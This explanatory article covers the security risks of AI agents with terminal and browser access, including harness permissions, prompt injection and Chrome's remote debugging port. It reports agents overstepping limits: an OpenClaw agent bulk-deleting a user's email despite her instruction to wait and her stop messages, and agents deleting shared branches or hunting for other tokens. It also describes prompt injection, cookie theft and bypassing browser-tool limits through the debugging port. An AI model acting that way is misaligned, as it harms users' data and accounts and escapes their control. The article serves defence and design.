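# Security risks of AI agents with terminal and browser access

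## What changes when an AI agent can use a terminal and a browser?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. A chatbot only returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent with a terminal, where users run programs by typing commands, can install software and edit or delete files. A browser also lets it read web pages, fill in forms and send messages from the user's accounts. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat apps.

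Terminal and browser access makes agents useful, but it is also the source of most of their security problems. The model chooses actions based on text, some of which strangers may have written, and the computer carries them out with the permissions of the person who started the program.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic describes the harness as the layer that provides the model's tools and manages the model's input. A tool call is a request in the model's output for the harness to perform one action, such as running a command or opening a page.

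Anthropic's guide to the loop gives the example of a user who asks for a fix to failing software tests. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model calls a tool to run the tests, and the harness runs them and returns output showing three failures. The model then uses tool calls to read the source file and the test file. It makes an edit and reruns the tests, which all pass. The loop ends when the model replies with text and no further tool call. The user's one-sentence request takes four turns to complete, and a larger task can take dozens of tool calls.

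Every action passes through the harness before it runs. The harness can allow a tool call, refuse it, or show the user an approval prompt, where they allow or refuse that one action. A stored permission, or allow-rule, lets matching actions run without a prompt. The harness can also pass the decision to a permission checker, a second model that allows or blocks actions in the person's place. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions with a permission checker making these decisions. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result, and it typically tries something else or reports that it cannot continue.

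The request, the tool calls and their results accumulate in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic warns in its guide that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in this step.

### Whose authority the agent uses

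A program's privilege is what it may read, change or contact. Operating systems grant privilege largely by user account, and an agent normally runs under the account of whoever started it, so the system treats the agent's commands as if that person had typed them. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." A programmer's agent can therefore reach private documents, passwords in configuration files and the keys to an employer's servers, as well as the current project.

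Some harnesses restrict an agent's access to files outside the project folder, but this restriction can be weaker than it looks. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent's file tools need approval to read or write outside the folder where the session began. According to Anthropic's security page, this boundary is a permission prompt, so a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version, but it takes no such snapshot of a remote database or a live website.

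A browser lets an agent act as the user on websites. When someone logs in to a site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with later requests to identify the user. The browser keeps cookies in a profile, along with saved passwords, history and settings. An agent working inside a signed-in profile needs no password, because the browser sends the cookies automatically. Anthropic's documentation for its Chrome extension states that Claude shares the browser's login state and can access any site where the user is already signed in. Claude pauses at login pages so that the user can log in, but this does not protect email or company systems that are already open. A site generally can't reliably tell the agent's clicks from the user's, because both arrive with the same cookie. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* acknowledges that the extension carries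 inherent risks despite its safety classifiers.

An agent with both tools can also move information between them. Text on a web page can influence the commands the agent runs on the user's computer, and the agent can enter the contents of a local file into a web form.

Agent software often adds its own services to the machine. OpenClaw, for example, has a gateway, a control service that receives requests and passes them to the agent and its tools. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, the gateway on a regular installation listens on the loopback address (127.0.0.1, or "localhost"), which a computer uses to reach its own services. Other machines cannot connect to the gateway directly, but programs on the same computer can, including browsers.

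Clients often communicate with such a service over a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection that a web page or program can open to a server. When a page opens one, the browser sends the page's origin (the scheme, host and port that identify its site). The service can check the origin and reject connections from unknown sites. It may also require a token, a secret string that grants access. A stolen token usually gives the thief the same access as its owner.

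### The confused deputy

Long before language models existed, security researchers called a program that misuses authority it legitimately holds a "confused deputy." *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in that directory so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

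Hardy rejected the obvious fixes. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, so the compiler could not refuse to write there. Checking for the billing file's name would protect only one sensitive file. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and could not specify which to use for a particular write. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. To send output to a file, a user would have to give the compiler a capability for that file, and this user had none for the billing records.

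Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, occurs when an agent reads text in a page, file or message and wrongly treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system but benefits from the model's access.

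The title refers to an older attack on databases, in which a malicious entry in a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate so that the database never interprets it as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they receive instructions and data as a single run of text and predict what comes next. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, mark outside material as data, or scan for likely attacks. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but he doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, whereas the confusion in Hardy's compiler could be fixed.

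David C advises limiting the consequences with safeguards that do not depend on a model. He asks designers to assume that an attacker might gain direct use of any tool the model can call. If the agent has a terminal and a signed-in browser, that attacker could do almost anything the user could. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a stranger's email, for example, would have only the privileges of that stranger. The rule directly addresses Hardy's problem, but it would also prevent much of what people want from an email agent, which has to read strangers' messages and act on them.

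### Dangerous actions without an attacker

Prompt injection requires someone to plant instructions, but agents also do damage when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. An overeager agent pursues the user's goal but takes steps that the user would not have approved. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a private test copy. The other two causes are prompt injection and a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see misalignment in practice, but that statement covers only the models it had at the time.

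Several of the published examples from the company's internal incident log involve ordinary requests. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, stored on a programmer's machine, a shared server or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

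In another case, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task. It began searching configuration files and environment variables (settings that programs pass to one another) for other tokens that might work, rather than asking for access. The agent's privileges let it read them, but whoever stored the tokens there could have meant them for a different job.

A third user said "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared computing cluster. The agent found the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without confirming that it belonged to the user. This could count as overeagerness or an honest mistake, because the categories overlap. Anthropic adapted these examples from its log for publication, so they illustrate kinds of failure but don't indicate how often each occurs.

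All of these are out-of-scope actions, meaning actions that go beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic notes that the defence is to block the action, whatever the cause. A harness can stop the deletion of shared branches without determining whether a vague request or a malicious web page led to it. But it still needs some information about what the user authorised, and the request "clean up old branches" does not make that clear.

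### An instruction is not a gate

In February 2026 an agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, whom The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* identifies as director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue had tested OpenClaw on a trial inbox for weeks, with good results, before using it on her real one. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she told the agent to check the inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she approved, but it began deleting messages in bulk. Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what was going on, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her later message to the agent, which says it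 stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". A software-generated summary in the incident record, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

Yue's explanation was that her real inbox, which was far larger than the test one, filled the context window and triggered compaction. By her account, the summary that replaced the older messages left out her instruction to wait. This is consistent with how Anthropic's guide describes compaction in Claude Code, and it would explain why the problem did not appear during weeks of use on the small inbox. It does not explain why the messages she sent during the deletion failed to stop the agent. Those messages may have arrived too late. In Claude Code, for example, a correction typed during a tool call waits until the call finishes, whereas pressing Escape cancels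 the call at once. Yue's posts do not make clear whether OpenClaw handled her messages similarly.

Either way, her instruction existed only as text for the model to read. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, likewise concludes from the incident that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, instructions influence what the model tries to do, but the harness enforces the permission rules, and no wording in a prompt changes what those rules allow. Users can put standing instructions in a file that the harness resends with every request, so compaction cannot remove them, but the model can still act against them.

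A gate in the harness that required approval for every deletion would have held the first one until Yue answered, whatever had happened to her original message. OpenClaw offers such approvals, but a May 2026 version of its security documentation describes a default for trusted, single-user setups in which commands run on the host machine without approval prompts, and calls this an intentional choice about user experience. Yue may have had other settings. After the deletions, the agent acknowledged that it had broken her rule and promised not to do it again, but the promise was just more text in the conversation, no more binding than her instruction had been.

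A gate must sit at a point that the agent's actions have to pass through. In the harness, that point is just before a tool call runs. Yan built a gate outside the harness using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and using external tools. The program sits between the agent and the tool server and applies the user's rules before forwarding a call. Such a gate covers only the calls that go through it, and an agent with a terminal may be able to reach the same service another way.

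A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to restrict what a program can reach. Course slides from UT Austin distinguish sandboxing, which determines what the agent can touch, from approval rules, which determine when it must ask. A sandbox's limits on files and network connections hold even when the agent has misjudged what a command will do. However, a sandbox cannot distinguish wanted from unwanted actions within those limits, so a sandboxed agent with permission to manage Yue's inbox could still have emptied it.

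## What does a browser's remote debugging port expose?

Many harnesses operate the browser for the agent through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), an interface Google built for programmers. CDP lets other programs inspect and control Chrome and related browsers. Chrome's own developer tools, where programmers examine a page's code and network traffic, use it. So do Puppeteer and Playwright, two widely used libraries for automating browsers, and Google's MCP server that lets coding agents debug websites.

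A remote debugging port is a numbered network channel on which a browser can accept CDP connections. A program can connect without a password and then control the whole browser, including any account the user has signed in to. According to a warning in the code of Chromium, the open-source project on which Google bases Chrome, the protocol "does not perform any authentication" and exposing it too widely can be a security risk.

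### How a program connects

Chrome opens a debugging port only when someone enables it, usually by starting the browser with a command-line switch that gives a port number. Recent versions also let a user enable debugging in a running browser and approve each connection. In Chromium's current code, the debugging server listens only on the loopback address, so other computers cannot reach it directly. If the switch gives the port number as zero, the browser picks a free port and writes its number to a file in the data directory, the folder that holds its profiles, where automation tools can find it.

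The client must then find the right WebSocket address. Google's official introduction, *Chrome DevTools Protocol*, describes several web resources that the browser serves on the port. One gives the browser's version and a WebSocket address for controlling the browser as a whole. Another lists the open tabs, with the title, web address and WebSocket address of each. The client connects to one of these WebSocket addresses and sends commands as short structured messages, and the browser returns results and event notices. Microsoft documents the same steps for Edge, whose protocol matches Chrome's.

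The browser's WebSocket address normally ends in a long random identifier. *When your user is an AI agent*, a personal essay by a developer who works on Chrome's tools for agents, explains that this identifier does not protect the browser as a password would, because any local program can request it from the same port. Chrome has also accepted several clients at once since version 63, so an agent's connection does not keep other programs out.

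### What a connected client can do

CDP groups its commands into domains, each covering one part of the browser. Chrome DevTools' *Network Domain* reference lists commands that return all the browser's cookies, read the content a site has sent, and add headers to outgoing requests. A client can also pause a request and change it before it leaves the browser. Chromium's code gives every client on the port access to all cookies, including those that websites mark HttpOnly to stop scripts on their pages from reading them.

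A CDP client can attach to any open tab, including those the user opened. It can read the page, take screenshots, fill in forms and run scripts. Browsers normally prevent a script on one site from reading another site's data, but the client works from outside the pages, so it can read a private message in one tab and post it through another.

Stolen cookies can also remain usable after the debugging connection closes. In *Hands in the Cookie Jar*, written for the security firm SpecterOps, Bui (2020) explained that a login cookie lets an attacker into a web application without the password or multi-factor authentication, because the site treats the login as already complete. Device-bound credentials tie a login to one machine and are meant to make copied cookies useless elsewhere.

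### Why this suited developers, and what an agent changes

The Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) has no password because its designers assumed the client was trustworthy. Programmers who debug a website need to see everything in the browser, and they normally start the client themselves. If the browser runs in a fresh profile with test accounts, a mistake does little harm.

Mozilla's *Security aspects of the Remote Agent* defends a similar design in Firefox on the assumption that once an attacker has shell access to the user's account, the browser can do little to protect its secrets. That was long a fair assumption on Windows. Google (2024) acknowledged that the Data Protection API, the Windows service protecting Chrome's cookies, guarded them against other users of the computer but not against malicious programs running as the same user.

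The assumption held less well on macOS, where Chrome keeps its encryption key in the Keychain, a system password store that can tie a secret to a particular application. During a security test, Bui's team had low-privileged access to a Mac and used the debugging port to get the user's Chrome cookies. Because Chrome decrypted the cookies, the port gave the team readable data that access to the files alone did not.

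An agent can't be fully trusted as a client of the debugging port, even when the user chose it and no malware is present, because a stranger's web page can influence it while it controls every tab. A test script only follows steps that its author wrote in advance. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, and here the deputy has authority over the user's whole browser. People also want agents to use their real accounts, which makes valuable cookies accessible through the port for as long as the agent runs.

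A CDP client receives the browser's cookies decrypted, while a program that reads the encrypted cookie file still needs the key. The essay on agents compares the port's risk to that of terminal access because an agent with a shell could read the cookie file anyway. The comparison is useful to a developer deciding how much to trust a tool, but it understates what the port adds.

An agent with an unrestricted terminal can use the debugging port to bypass the limits on its browser tools. A harness may offer the model only a few browser actions, such as clicking and reading a page, but the commands the agent runs in the terminal are local programs, and the port accepts connections from them as it does from any other local program.

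Users also cannot rely on browser contexts, which are separate sets of cookies and site data within one browser, much like private windows. Chrome's tools for agents offer them so that a developer can, for example, test a chat application as two users at once. According to the essay, they are not a security boundary, because a client connected to the browser can list and attach to the tabs in every context.

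### From cookie theft to Chrome 136

*Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (Harris, 2025) traces discussion of cookie theft through remote debugging back to 2018. Bui credits a blog post from that year. Encrypting the cookies on disk did not prevent the theft, because the browser decrypted them for the debugging client.

Google's first major change addressed a different method of cookie theft, in which malware read the stored cookies directly. In July 2024, Google introduced App-Bound Encryption in Chrome 127 for Windows. When Chrome encrypts a cookie, a service running with system privileges records the application's identity in the encrypted data. The service later decrypts the cookie only for an application with the same identity. Google began with cookies and planned to extend the protection to passwords, payment data and other login tokens.

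This gave Chrome a defence against programs running under the user's own account, which the older Windows protection lacked. Google acknowledged that malware could still succeed by gaining system privileges or injecting code into Chrome, though both are more likely to alert security software. The protection is therefore strongest in companies that do not let employees run downloaded files as administrators. It also ties the encryption key to one machine, which causes problems for companies whose employees use the same profile on several computers.

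App-Bound Encryption did not prevent cookie theft through the debugging port, because a CDP client gets the cookies from Chrome, which is allowed to decrypt them. Harris reported in March 2025 that the encryption had substantially reduced this type of account hijacking, but that attackers had used remote debugging more often since its release. He based this on Google's internal data, public blog posts and cookie-extraction tools. The timing is consistent with attackers switching methods, but he gave no figures, so the size of any shift is unknown.

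Since version 136, Chrome has therefore ignored the debugging switches for the default data directory, which holds most people's everyday profiles. Anyone who wants to debug Chrome this way must now point it to a different directory, which starts without the user's cookies, history or extensions. Harris adds that the new directory uses a different encryption key, so a debuggable copy of Chrome does not have the key to the user's ordinary data. If the key were the same, copying the encrypted cookies into the new directory might have bypassed the restriction.

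Chromium's code from August 2026 still contains the check, which applies on Windows, macOS and Linux. If Chrome cannot determine whether it is using the default directory, it does not start the debugging server. However, the check is active only in Google-branded builds, and Microsoft's instructions for Edge describe a separate profile as optional, so other Chromium-based browsers may not have the same protection.

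The Chrome 136 rule also depends on where the data is, not how sensitive it is. If a user creates a separate directory for an agent and signs in to a work email account there, any client on the port can access that account. Chrome for Testing, a version of the browser that Google provides for automation, is exempt from the rule. That is reasonable for test accounts, but anyone who signs in to personal accounts in it loses the rule's protection.

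*Return of the Cookie Monster* (Gomez, 2026), an August report for SpecterOps, found that an attacker who can already run code on a Windows computer can still enable CDP inside a running Chrome or Edge browser, with the user's real profile. Device-bound cookies do not prevent this because the attacker works through the victim's own browser. Gomez remarks that it can be easier to use the browser the way an AI agent would.

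The same month, The Hacker News' *AmnesiaStealer Hijacks Chromium Sessions to Give Attackers Live Browser Control on macOS* (2026) described malware that uses CDP to let criminals control a victim's browser live. Mozilla's pessimism about attackers with shell access is therefore still partly justified. But Google's stated aim was to make theft harder and easier to detect, and defenders can look for signs that an attacker is interfering with a running browser. Gomez suggests monitoring for other programs that tamper with the browser's process.

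### Ports and pipes

A program can also control a browser through a pipe, a direct channel between two programs on the same computer. Puppeteer has an option to do this, using two extra data streams to the browser instead of a WebSocket. *BrowserLogsPipeBrowserProcessLauncher.cs*, a source file from Microsoft's Aspire development tools, calls this a "private CDP pipe". The program that launches the browser creates the pipe, and the browser inherits one end when it starts.

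The pipe carries the same commands as the port, but it has no port number or network address for another program to find. A web page cannot open a WebSocket to it, and an unrelated program cannot simply connect. An agent's shell commands do not automatically gain access to a pipe that the harness holds, so restrictions on the browser tools are harder to bypass than they are with an open port.

A pipe does not make the program that holds it more trustworthy. If a malicious page misleads the agent, the harness will still send the agent's commands through the pipe. Malware could also start its own browser with a pipe, which is why Chrome 136 restricts both the port and pipe switches. The main practical drawback is that the program has to launch the browser itself, so a pipe does not suit an agent that needs to connect to a browser already in use. Puppeteer uses a WebSocket by default.

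### Loopback and public addresses

All programs on a machine use the same loopback address, even those run under different user accounts, so another person's program on a shared computer may be able to reach the port.

Some developers need to connect to a browser on another machine or inside a container, a packaged environment with its own network settings. Chromium had a switch that let a browser running without a window accept debugging connections on another address, and it came with a warning about the lack of authentication. Anyone who can reach a port exposed this way can control the browser. Some agents' own control services have also lacked authentication.

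A service can offer CDP over the internet more safely by putting its own access control in front of it. Cloudflare requires developers to create an API token with a specific permission before they use CDP with its hosted browsers, according to its documentation page *Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP)*. Mozilla likewise tells anyone who offers remote access to Firefox to supply their own encryption, authentication and authorisation. In a 2018 discussion, Chromium developer Pavel Feldman suggested using an SSH tunnel, which carries the connection between machines over an encrypted link and lets the port stay on loopback.

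### How Chrome and Firefox keep web pages out

Web pages are a special case because their scripts run on the user's computer, in a browser that can reach loopback addresses. In March 2018 the Chromium project began checking the Host header, the part of a web request that names the intended server. The change, *check Host header for being IP or localhost when connecting over RDP* (Feldman, 2018), rejects requests that name an ordinary domain.

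Cardaci (2018), in *Host header is specified and is not an IP address or localhost*, guessed that the Host header check was meant to prevent DNS rebinding. In that attack, a malicious site changes the address behind its domain name so that a visitor's browser contacts a local service while still treating it as part of the site. The check blocks these requests because their Host header still contains the site's name. Cardaci noted that the check did not cover WebSocket connections at first, but Chromium's current code applies it to them too. Because the check accepts any IP address, it does not protect a port that someone has exposed to the internet.

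Since version 111, released in 2023, Chrome has rejected a WebSocket connection from a web page unless the page's origin is on a list set at start-up. Zhang (2023), in *ChromeDriver 111.0.5563.19 unable to establish connection to chrome*, encountered this check in a beta version when a testing tool could no longer connect. lmvco, a developer who had a similar failure on Android, traced it to the same release. Chrome's error message lists two fixes, allowing the rejected origin or allowing all origins, and the second removes the check for every website.

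The origin check stops web pages because they cannot omit the Origin header. Other programs can, and Chrome accepts connections without one. This is sensible for debugging tools, which have no website to name in the header, but it means the check does not identify the connecting program.

Firefox's Remote Agent, the part of the browser that accepts automation commands, resembles Chrome's debugging server. It uses a different protocol, WebDriver BiDi, which can also intercept traffic and extract cookies. Like Chrome's server, the Remote Agent listens on loopback and has no authentication or encryption. It starts only when someone supplies a command-line switch, and by default it accepts only connections that have no Origin header and whose Host header gives an IP address or a local name.

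Firefox differs most clearly in what a client can control after it connects. By default, it limits clients to web content in its tabs, and a separate switch grants access to the browser's internal functions and the host system. This reduces the damage beyond the browser, but clients can still reach a user's email and bank account because those are web content. Mozilla's documentation describes no equivalent of Chrome 136's rule about the default data directory, which is consistent with Mozilla's view of attackers who already have shell access.

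### Which attackers each measure stops

The Host and origin checks defend against a malicious web page that tries to connect to the port. Binding the port to loopback blocks connections from other computers, unless someone has forwarded the port. Malware running as the user can get past both defences. App-Bound Encryption makes it harder for that malware to read stored cookies on Windows, and Chrome 136 prevents it from simply restarting Chrome with the user's everyday profile open to debugging. Neither reliably stops an attacker who can interfere with the running browser.

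None of these measures stops an agent with a legitimate connection from following instructions hidden in a page. The most useful protection in that case is a separate browser profile signed in to only the accounts the task needs. This limits what the agent can misuse, although those accounts are still at risk.

Organisations that don't need remote debugging can disable it by policy. Tenable's *2.32 Ensure 'Allow remote debugging' is set to 'Disabled'* reproduces a security benchmark that recommends this for Chrome, which allows remote debugging by default. Microsoft's *Allow remote debugging* describes an equivalent policy for Edge. In Chromium's current code, disabling remote debugging by policy also blocks the newer mode described in Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025), which lets an agent connect to a live browser session after the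 user approves a dialog.

| Setting | What it protects |
|---|---|
| Remote debugging disabled by policy | The browser, from programs that request debugging through its normal switches or approval mode |
| Separate data directory | The cookies, passwords and history in the user's everyday profile |
| Pipe instead of a port | The debugging connection, from web pages, other computers and unrelated local programs |
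| Loopback address only | The port, from direct connections by other computers |
| No extra allowed origins | The port, from WebSocket connections opened by web pages |
| App-Bound Encryption left on (Windows) | Stored cookies, from other programs running as the same user |

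## How can an agent be let into a signed-in browser?

An agent that works in a separate browser profile cannot reach the accounts signed in on the user's everyday profile. This is safer, but it rules out some jobs people want help with, such as finding a fault on a page behind a company login.

Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* explains why people connect agents to a browser already in use. Internal dashboards often require a virtual private network or single sign-on (one company login for many services), and asking an agent to sign in often fails. In one example, a user has a company's test dashboard open and asks the agent why a tooltip does not appear over one point on a chart. Other problems depend on a state that is hard to recreate, such as a complex checkout or an error the user reproduced by hand. Google also wanted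 to let developers select a failed network request in Chrome's developer tools and ask the agent to investigate it.

An agent that needs only a login may not need access to the user's everyday browser profile. Google's MCP server for coding agents, now called Chrome DevTools for agents, starts Chrome with a separate data directory by default. The user can then sign in by hand to only the account the task needs. However, a half-finished checkout is harder to move to that browser.

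### How Chrome's auto-connect works

Google announced auto-connect in December 2025 for Chrome 144. It lets the MCP server request a debugging session with a running browser, including one that uses the default profile.

The user first opens a developer page in Chrome and enables remote debugging, which is off by default. They also turn on auto-connect in the MCP server's configuration. When the agent tries to use the browser, the server requests a session from Chrome, and Chrome shows a dialog in which the user can allow or refuse it. Google says it added the dialog to prevent misuse by malicious actors. During the session, Chrome displays a banner that reads "Chrome is being controlled by automated test software."

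Each approval covers one connection. According to *When your user is an AI agent*, the approval ends when the tool disconnects or the browser restarts, and the dialog has no option to allow all future requests.

The essay describes this as keeping a person involved at every step, but that applies only to the steps for connecting. After the user clicks Allow, the consent flow does not prompt them again about the pages the agent opens or the forms it submits. The banner shows that a program controls the browser, but not what the program is doing. If the user wants to approve individual actions, the agent's harness has to provide the prompts.

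### What one click grants

Clicking Allow gives the agent access to the whole profile, even if the user wants help with only one tab. According to Chrome for Developers, this includes open tabs, cookies, data that websites store on the user's computer, and other data that scripts can read. A developer who approves a connection to fix a button on a test site may also give the agent access to their email. A malicious comment on the test site could then influence an agent that can read and send the developer's messages.

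The guide advises people to use auto-connect only with agents they trust and to be careful about what they put in prompts. It also says that the MCP server runs locally and does not send browser data, session tokens or telemetry to Google. This is hard to reconcile with the server's configuration reference, also from Chrome for Developers, which lists usage statistics as on by default. According to the reference, the server also sends web addresses from performance traces to a Google service to fetch data on real users' experience, unless the user turns this off. The guide's assurance covers only the MCP server, and page content that the agent reads still goes to the model, which often runs on another company's computers.

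The server has settings that restrict what the agent can do with its connection. Users can block certain web addresses or, since Chrome 149, allow only those that match a list. They can also remove sensitive headers from the network data that the agent receives, or disable groups of tools, such as those for input. Chrome for Developers' *New in DevTools* (2026), published in September, describes new controls that stop the agent from running its own JavaScript in pages.

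These settings limit the tools the server offers, but they don't narrow the permission Chrome grants it. The number of tools is also a poor guide to what an agent can do. One reduced mode has only three tools, for navigation, screenshots and running scripts, but a script in a signed-in page can do much of what the missing tools could.

### The request for lasting approval

People who use auto-connect every day have to approve the same agent repeatedly. Issue 825 on the project's GitHub page is a feature request for approval that persists after a restart. *When your user is an AI agent* quotes the Chrome team's objection that every simple solution would also let any program on the machine easily access the user's Chrome data.

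The objection follows from CDP's lack of authentication. If Chrome saved the user's approval of a connection, it would need a reliable way to recognise the same program next time. Otherwise, malware could use an approval meant for a coding agent. The developers have discussed a checkbox to remember the choice, a setting that authorises connections in advance, and a stored token. A token would distinguish its holder from other programs, but only as long as those programs could not read it. According to the essay, all three would let a program into the browser with nobody present to approve it.

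None of these had shipped when the essay appeared, and there is no sign that any has since. The September recap lists new security controls for the tools but no lasting approval. As of late November 2026, the configuration reference still tells users to click Allow when the agent tries to connect and lists no option for skipping the dialog.

People who see the same dialog every day may stop reading it. They can avoid the dialog by starting Chrome with an ordinary debugging port, the reference's suggested fallback when auto-connect does not work. Any local program can use that port, but since Chrome 136 this method has required a data directory other than the user's everyday one. For an agent that needs only a test account, it may therefore expose less of the user's data than auto-connect does.

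### Why a browser context is not enough

Giving the agent its own browser context does not protect the user's personal accounts, because all contexts belong to one browser process and share its CDP connection. A separate data directory requires a second instance of Chrome, which runs as its own process. A client connected to that instance cannot use CDP to list the tabs or request the cookies of the user's everyday browser. Keeping two sets of accounts apart therefore requires a separate directory and Chrome process for each.

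The essay describes this as operating-system-level isolation and says that nothing in the debugging session can read from the user's real profile. This is true of the debugging connection, but it may not hold for an agent that also has an unrestricted terminal. Both directories normally belong to the same user account, so the agent's shell commands may be able to copy or delete files in either one. Encryption makes copied cookies harder to use but does not prevent deletion.

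### Three places an agent might run

How much these measures help depends on who else uses the browser and whether anyone is watching the agent. *When your user is an AI agent* distinguishes between a developer's own machine, shared systems, and fleets of unattended agents.

Auto-connect is meant for a developer's own machine, where the developer is present to answer the dialog, can see the agent changing the page, and can stop it. The essay compares this to sharing a screen with a colleague who is helping to fix a bug, which most people would do only with someone they trust. A connected agent has more access than that colleague, because it can read cookies that never appear on the screen and act in tabs the developer is not looking at.

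Shared systems include cloud-hosted browsers, test sites used by a whole team, and continuous integration servers, which automatically build and test software after each change. Several people or programs may use the same browser, and an automated server may have nobody available to click Allow. For these systems, the essay recommends a separate data directory and Chrome process. Google's MCP server can also create a temporary directory and delete it when the browser closes, so that one job's logins don't remain for the next. These measures work well for software tests, which can use test accounts that contain no private messages or payment details.

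Fleets of unattended agents are the hardest case. They might visit many websites to collect data or compare prices, with no person following each session. A malicious page that works against one agent could work against every agent that visits it. Browsers' existing rules about what one site may read from another protect websites from each other, but they do not stop an agent from reading hostile text on a page it has good reason to visit.

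For fleets, the essay recommends disposable profiles without personal logins or payment methods. It also suggests limiting agents to approved domains, although an approved site can still carry an attack in a user's comment or an advertisement. Operators can record sessions and look for unusual navigation or signs that data is leaving. According to the essay, most teams building browser agents postpone such auditing or never do it, but it cites no survey.

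Disposable profiles are the most dependable of these measures because an agent cannot leak an account it cannot access. They are also the hardest to apply when the agent has to place orders or answer customers. A business can create accounts for these tasks with low spending limits or few permissions.

### OpenClaw's advice on profiles and remote browsers

OpenClaw runs on its user's own machine, but the user may be somewhere else, as Yue was when the agent deleted her email. It can therefore act in personal accounts with as little supervision as agents in an unattended fleet.

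OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* tells users to give the agent a dedicated browser profile, which is the default, rather than their everyday one. It recommends disabling browser sync and password managers in the agent's profile where possible. Sync can copy passwords and other data into that profile from the user's main one. The page also advises treating downloads as untrusted and keeping them in an isolated folder.

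OpenClaw can also attach to an existing Chrome session through Google's MCP server. The documentation warns that this mode is not "safer", because the agent can act as the user anywhere the profile can reach.

A browser extension lets users give the agent narrower access. In its "Selected tabs" mode, the agent can use only tabs that the user has put in a particular tab group. "All tabs" covers every ordinary tab in the profile except those the user has paused. Both modes exclude incognito windows and Chrome's internal pages. Selected tabs is much closer to what a person means when asking for help with one page. Yet OpenClaw recommends All tabs for a newly paired personal browser, which fits poorly with its advice to keep the agent out of that browser.

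The browser can also run on a different machine from OpenClaw's gateway. In that case, OpenClaw treats control of the browser as operator access to everything the browser profile can reach, so anyone who takes over the gateway can also use the accounts signed in to that profile. OpenClaw advises keeping both machines on a private network and never exposing browser control ports to the local network or the public internet.

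OpenClaw's *Browser security* adds that users should treat the address of a remote CDP connection as a secret, like a token, because the address may be all a client needs to connect. It recommends using encrypted connections and short-lived tokens, and keeping these secrets in environment variables or a secrets manager (a program that stores credentials and controls access to them) rather than in configuration files. Environment variables make it less likely that someone will share a token along with a configuration file, but they do less to hide it from the agent. One agent in Anthropic's incident log searched environment variables for tokens after an authentication error.

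OpenClaw's browser also blocks private and internal network addresses by default, so that a web page cannot easily direct the agent to a company's internal systems. However, agents that can already run any command on the gateway's machine may open local services in OpenClaw's own managed browser unless the user has set a policy. OpenClaw describes the block as a check on individual requests, and some traffic can get past it, so full prevention requires controlling outgoing traffic from outside the browser.

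### How Google protects Chrome's own agent

Google also builds a Gemini-based agent into Chrome. Because Google controls both the agent and the browser, it can add checks between the model's decision and the action on the page. Parker (2025) described these checks for Google's Chrome security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*.

A planning model proposes each action, but it is exposed to prompt injection because it reads web pages. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page cannot reach it directly. If a user has asked for a T-shirt and the planner proposes sending an email, the critic should reject that action. The planner then receives feedback and tries again, and it can return control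 to the user after repeated failures. The critic's isolation leaves it with less context, which Parker considers acceptable because it only has to approve or reject actions.

The browser also limits which sites the agent may use. For each task, a gating function that does not see untrusted web content decides which origins are relevant. The full design, called Agent Origin Sets, has one list of origins that the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also click and type. If a page contains an advertisement from an unlisted origin, the browser hides the advertisement from the model. Information from the permitted sites can go only to origins on the second list. An agent shopping for clothes should therefore be unable to read the user's email or post the contents of the shopping account on an unrelated site.

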